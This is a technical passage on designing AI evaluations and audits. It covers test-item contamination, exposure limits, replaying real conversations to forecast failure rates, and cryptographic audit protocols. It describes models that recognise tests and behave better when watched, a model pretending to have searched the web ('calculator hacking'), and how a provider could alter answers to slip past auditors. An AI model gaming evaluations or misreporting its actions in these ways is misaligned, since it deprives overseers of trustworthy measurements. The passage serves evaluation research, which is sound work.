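| 1 | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | no items left |

If the model passes 60% of new items and 90% of those its developer has trained it on, it will score 90% on the fixed set from the second round onwards. With random draws, its expected score rises gradually to about 79% in round 21.

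Random draws also let the evaluator measure how much training on old items has raised the score. In round 21, about 160 of the 250 items will have appeared before and about 90 will not. Since chance decided which items appeared earlier, the two groups should be equally hard. A gap of 30 points between them, with a standard error of about 6, would be clear evidence that the developer had trained on old items. The evaluator could then get an unbiased estimate from the 90 new items alone, although the standard error would rise from about 3.1 points to 5.2. This works only if items stay secret until they are drawn. A fixed set doesn't allow this comparison, because every item in it has been exposed equally often.

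Smaller samples expose the pool more slowly. With 100 items per round, the developer would have seen only a third of the pool after 20 rounds, but the standard error in each round would be about 4.9 points.

### Exposure limits in computerised tests

Adaptive tests repeatedly use a few highly discriminating items, so their best items lose their value first. In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan showed how easily others could exploit this when it sent employees to take the new computerised version of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools, and they memorised many of the questions.

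A simple defence is to choose at random among the five or ten most informative items. Another method, which Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, sets a ceiling on the share of test takers who see any one item. Suppose the ceiling is 20% and the selection rule would pick an item for 80% of test takers. Each time the rule picks that item, the computer administers it with a probability of one quarter and otherwise moves on to another. Blocking one item makes the rule pick others more often, so test designers have to find the right probabilities by repeated simulation. A third approach uses less discriminating items early in the test, when the ability estimate is still rough, and keeps the most discriminating ones for later.

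All of these methods reduce precision, because some test takers get less informative items. Suppose a test has 20 questions, and the pool contains 20 excellent items with discrimination 2 and 80 good ones with discrimination 1.5, all matched to the test taker's ability. By the formula a²P(1 − P), each excellent item provides 1 unit of information and each good one 0.56. Without a limit, everyone gets the 20 excellent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.22. If no item may go to more than 20% of test takers, the test has to use all 100 items equally often, so each person gets about four excellent items and 16 good ones. This raises the standard error by 24%, to about 0.28.

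A ceiling on how often each item is used protects less well against AI developers than against the human test-takers it was designed for. A person remembers some of the questions, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can record every prompt, so one use is enough to expose an item to that company and all its later models. If an evaluator tests ten models from the same company under a 20% ceiling and selects items independently for each test, the company has an 89% chance of seeing any given item used at that rate.

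## Tests of designs that hide or disguise the probes

Limiting exposure keeps test items fresh, but a model can still recognise a fresh item as a test, and a provider can still alter the model's answers when it knows an auditor is asking. Evaluators can avoid both problems by grading what the system has already done for real users.

### Grading records of real use

An evaluator with a log of past interactions can grade a random sample of them and estimate the failure rate with the usual formulas. The fixed-response assumption holds, as it does in a replay of stored benchmark results, but the logged answers come from real use, so the estimate is not biased by the system recognising tests.

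The estimate applies only to the part of the log that the evaluator can use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. To protect privacy, they removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software, coding sessions and conversations with attached files.

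The excluded conversations have an inclusion probability of zero. Suppose they make up 30% of traffic, and the system's failure rate is 100 per 100,000 in them and 10 per 100,000 in the rest. The true overall rate is then 37 per 100,000, but the estimate from the usable log averages 10 per 100,000, however many conversations the evaluator grades.

A log also can't include failures that haven't happened yet. An unreleased model has no log, and a released one may fail in new ways when users give it new tools or more responsibility.

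### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues partly solve the problem of the missing log by putting an unreleased model into old conversations:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Grade the responses, and use the share with a given fault as a forecast of its rate after release.
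5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

GPT-5.2 was asked to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation, to test whether a model could recognise these replays as tests. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another searched for any reasoning about oversight.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
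|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

In the bias formula (r − f)(t − u), r − f is about −0.3 percentage points for the replays and 95 points for the scheming tests. If the model never failed when it suspected a test and failed 5% of the time otherwise, the replays would overstate its failure rate by about 0.01 points and the scheming tests would understate it by 4.7 points.

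This was the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 had written both the old turns and the new response. When an evaluator tests a different model, the earlier answers keep the old model's style. Even when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the latest messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed, and this share did not decline steadily as they replaced more messages. They recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family where possible.

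A model might also notice that it didn't write the earlier answers. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this with 500 transcripts that already contain misaligned actions, and checks whether the model objects to them. A misaligned model that could tell a planted history from its own could object to the planted one and stay silent about its own misbehaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

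The comparison after release provides the failure rate in real use, which the experiments on evaluation awareness lacked. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the post that accompanies the paper, reports that the median forecast is off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their replay-based forecasts for 20 kinds of fault before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts were more accurate than estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts in six of the nine categories where the two could be compared. Compared with assuming that the new model would fail as often as the previous one, the forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average by the measure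 chosen in advance. They had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A replay can therefore give a badly wrong estimate even when it looks like real use to the model.

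The method can't measure very rare failures either. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on files, websites and other programs that have since changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the damage that the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

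They then showed GPT-5.4 the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had improved the imitator over eight rounds against this type of judge, so a different kind of judge might find differences this one missed.

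An outside institute has less material for building realistic tests. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, AISI intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and system prompt. It had no record of what each tool would have returned, so the language model running the test generated made-up output. The result was realistic enough for ordinary tasks, but the sabotage scenarios remained recognisable as tests, and AISI had no real sabotage cases to recreate.

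AISI's method can also affect the sample. If the tested model refuses or says it is being tested, the model running the evaluation can go back and try another approach. Suppose the tested model mentions tests in 20% of attempts, and the evaluator goes back once whenever that happens. The tested model will mention a test in the last attempt in only 4% of scenarios, but in at least one attempt in 20%. AISI reports both kinds of figure, along with the average over all attempts, because counting only the last attempt would miss most of the suspicion.

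*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds (2026)* uses about 3,000 Claude Code transcripts donated by four research fellows. The researchers drew 20 at random to test realism and 50 to replay. In survey terms this is a sample of four clusters, so even replaying every transcript would show little about how other people use Claude Code.

### Adding and removing signs of a test

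An evaluator who has to invent a task can't compare it with a real record, but can measure how much particular signs of testing affect the result. For each of n tasks, the evaluator writes one version with the cue, such as an obviously fake company name, and one without. The two versions are otherwise identical and run in separate conversations. The estimated effect of the cue is

effect = (1/n) × Σ (yₖ(with cue) − yₖ(without cue))

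Both versions contain the same task, so its difficulty cancels when the evaluator compares the results. Suppose a system fails 3% of tasks without the cue and 1% with it, and the tasks in the 1% are all among the 3%. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 if the evaluator used 400 different tasks for each version. Random variation between runs would reduce the advantage of pairing.

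Subtracting the estimated effect removes the bias only if the evaluator has varied every cue that matters. The table shows two systems that both fail 5% of the time in real use. The evaluator removes the cues on a list, but the tests contain others.

| | The cues add up | Any one cue is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with all cues | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate without the listed cues | 3% | 1% |
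| Estimated effect of the listed cues | −2 points | 0 |
| Failure rate in real use | 5% | 5% |
| Bias that remains after correction | −2 points | −4 points |

In the right-hand column, the experiment shows no effect, even though four-fifths of the failures are hidden because the model recognizes the test. Removing the listed cues changes nothing because the remaining ones are enough to reveal the test. A null result can mean either that the model ignores signs of testing or that the evaluator missed some. Real records give a better baseline because comparing a real case with a test built from it captures the effect of cues that nobody listed. But these records exist only for things people already do with the system.

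Some cues are also part of the task. AISI varied whether the tested model was helping to change itself or some other AI system. The pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 was generally more suspicious when working on itself, but its overall refusal rate did not change. A model might have good reason to treat work on itself differently even in real use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suspecting a test.

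Effects can also differ between models. When AISI removed instructions that pushed the model running the test to look for misbehaviour, the tested models' refusals rose slightly for the pre-release Opus 4.5 but fell for Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a correction measured on one model will apply to another.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

When the provider rather than the model adapts, the auditor can hide which cases count. In the earlier audit of 400 cases, altering two answers was enough to hide a gap one percentage point over the limit. If the audit includes 20 check items, cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, the auditor would catch this alteration only about 9.5% of the time, even if the provider can't tell which cases they are.

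Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that forces a provider to alter more answers if it wants to mislead the auditor, without giving the auditor more to read. The auditor and provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider records its answers to all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that would reveal any later change. The auditor then draws a random subset and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones the auditor reads.

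To see how the retrieval works, suppose the stored answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends encrypted versions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The provider multiplies each by the matching answer and adds up the results while they are still encrypted. The sum equals the third answer, because the others are multiplied by zero, and only the auditor can decrypt it. In tests on a one-gibibyte database, a retrieval took about 0.12 seconds.

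A provider that doesn't know which 400 answers count has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. Suppose that set has 2,000 cases, half from each group, with approval rates near 50%, a limit of 10 points and a true gap of 11. Ordinary sampling theory then gives these approximate figures:

| Answers altered out of 2,000 | Remaining gap | Chance of passing the audit | Chance that 20 check items reveal it |
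|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 points | 41% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 points | 50% | 9.5% |
| 84 | 2.6 points | 95% | 58% |
| 110 | 0 | 97% | 68% |

If the provider scales up its two alterations to ten out of 2,000, the chance of detection stays at 9.5%. The extra protection comes from the provider's uncertainty about the sample. To be nearly sure of passing, the provider has to cut the gap well below the limit, and the extra alterations this takes make it more likely to be caught. A provider willing to risk failing would gain much less from cheating but would also be much less likely to be caught.

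The paper's main theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(gap − limit + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

Here n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit and in the candidate set. The square-root term is the safety margin against an unlucky draw. The formula is conservative, so fewer alterations may be enough, as the table shows. In this example, the margin for a 95% chance of passing is 21 points, and the provider would need a gap below zero to satisfy the formula.

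Godinot and colleagues applied the formulas to models trained on three datasets, assuming a provider that wants to hide half its gap. On credit-card default data, with gender as the protected attribute, the number of alterations rose from 38 to 152, and the chance that 50 check items would reveal them rose from 20% to 36%. On criminal-justice data, with race as the attribute, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. On online posts, where one group was very small, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

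The researchers calculated these probabilities rather than measuring them in attacks by a provider trying to avoid detection. The roughly twofold improvement also depends on their assumption that the provider would remove the whole permitted gap instead of half, which they made because the safety margin was larger than the gap in all seven settings. Removing the whole gap doubles the share of altered answers, which roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is small.

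The protocol doesn't stop a model from recognising the candidate set as a test. If the model behaves better on all 2,000 cases, any random subset will reflect that better behaviour. The check items can then help only if their true answers come from ordinary use. Godinot and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the provider runs its model on encrypted queries that the provider can't read, though this is still slow and costly for large models. Encryption would hide the queries from the company, but the model would still process their content and could respond to any signs of testing in it.

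### Checking answers against outside knowledge

The check items are a small example of a more general method, in which the auditor compares the provider's answers with those an honest system would probably give. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses an auditor with a private set of labelled cases, such as social-media posts that a moderation system clearly should or shouldn't remove. An honest system will make some mistakes on these cases, so the auditor concludes that someone has altered the answers only if the error rate is above a set limit.

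Suppose the auditor has 400 labelled cases, half from each group, and an honest system gets 15% of them wrong. If the provider alters answers without knowing which are wrong, 85% of its changes turn right answers into wrong ones and the other 15% correct wrong ones. Altering 1% of the answers therefore raises the error rate by 0.7 points. If the auditor allows an error rate of up to 20%, the provider can alter about 28 answers, enough to hide a gap of 14 points between the groups. A 17% limit would let it hide a gap of only about 5.5 points, but an honest provider would exceed that limit by chance about one time in eight.

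The labelled cases have to stay private, so public benchmarks are poor evidence of a provider's honesty. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider can always choose a set of answers that looks both plausible and fair if it knows exactly which answers the auditor would consider plausible. If the audit is worth running, at least one such set exists, and a provider that knows the auditor's criteria can find it.

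This method works better for fairness audits than for safety tests. A lender that hides discrimination has to approve people it would normally reject, so some of its answers look wrong. But a model that hides dangerous behaviour in a test gives the correct answer by refusing. Comparing its refusals with the correct answers therefore can't expose the hidden behaviour, so the auditor needs to know how the same model responds to users.

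In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues get that information from the public interface. The auditor sends queries through the connection that the provider offers auditors, compares the answers with what ordinary users receive, and counts the mismatches. Some mismatches occur without manipulation because the two sources record different things. In their example, the public interface shows a person's name but not their gender, so the auditor guesses the gender with a rule based on French first names, which is right 94.2% of the time. An honest provider would then produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the auditor would suspect manipulation only if there were more than about a dozen.

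In the paper's simulation, a provider discriminates against women and hides it by turning 32% of women's rejections into approvals. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the auditor detected this 70% of the time. The paper's formula would give nearly 100% for the same inputs, so the figure is uncertain. One possible reason for the difference is that the provider altered only women's results, which spreads the mismatches more thinly over all the comparisons.

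The auditor also has to measure the innocent mismatch rate independently, because a provider that supplied the figure could claim a rate high enough to explain away its own alterations. For a language model, the simplest version of this audit is to send the same prompts through the auditor's connection and through ordinary paid accounts. That would expose a company that gives auditors a special model, but not a model that recognises the prompts themselves, because such a model would behave equally well on both connections.

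### Secret items and public checks

Most of these remedies depend on secrecy, which makes the results hard for others to verify. When an evaluator keeps the items private, outsiders can't tell if it made grading mistakes or chose a convenient sample. Publishing the items lets others repeat the test but also lets developers train their systems on those items.

Evaluators can let outsiders partly check a secret test by publishing items they have retired from it. Suppose an evaluator publishes a random 25 of the 250 items after each test, with the model's responses and grades. If readers find no grading errors in the 25, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% of all the grades are wrong. The evaluator loses only a tenth of the items, although the developer may have recorded the other 225 anyway. Outsiders can also run the published items themselves, as long as the provider still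 offers that version of the model.

The evaluator can also prove that the draw was fair. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the numbered item list and the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates the draw. The fingerprint reveals neither, but it would no longer match if the evaluator changed either one. After the test, the evaluator reveals the seed, and anyone can check which item numbers the seed selects. If each item also has its own fingerprint, readers can confirm that the retired items were on the original list.

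An evaluator who commits to a seed can still bias the sample by trying several seeds first. In the earlier pool with a failure rate of 8.9%, a random sample of 400 has a standard error of 1.4 points. An evaluator who already knew the outcomes and tried 1,000 seeds could typically find a sample off by more than four points in the preferred direction. To prevent this, the evaluator can commit to the list first and then combine its secret seed with a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a later public lottery. The developer still can't predict the draw, because part of the seed stays secret until the test is over.

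Forecasts based on public conversations are easier to reproduce but less accurate than those based on private ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which anyone can download. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and identified the better of two models 64% of the time. OpenAI warns that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that people now use AI differently than they did in 2023 and 2024, when researchers collected the data. Developers can also train on these conversations, which may make them less useful for testing if evaluators come to rely on them.

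Auditors can also combine their evidence without showing one another their prompts. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which organisations such as hospitals and employers each test a language model on their own records and share only the totals. Adding up the totals gives the same fairness gap as one large audit of all the records.

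The weakness is that nobody can check a total without seeing the cases behind it. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones made a 23-point gap seem acceptable by submitting invented totals. Biswas and colleagues therefore spread the audit over several rounds and give less weight to auditors whose new totals don't fit their earlier ones. In tests with two language models, no clearly unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small distortion could change the verdict. The method also assumes that the provider can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic, which is more plausible when the queries use real patient records or job applications than when they are written for a test.
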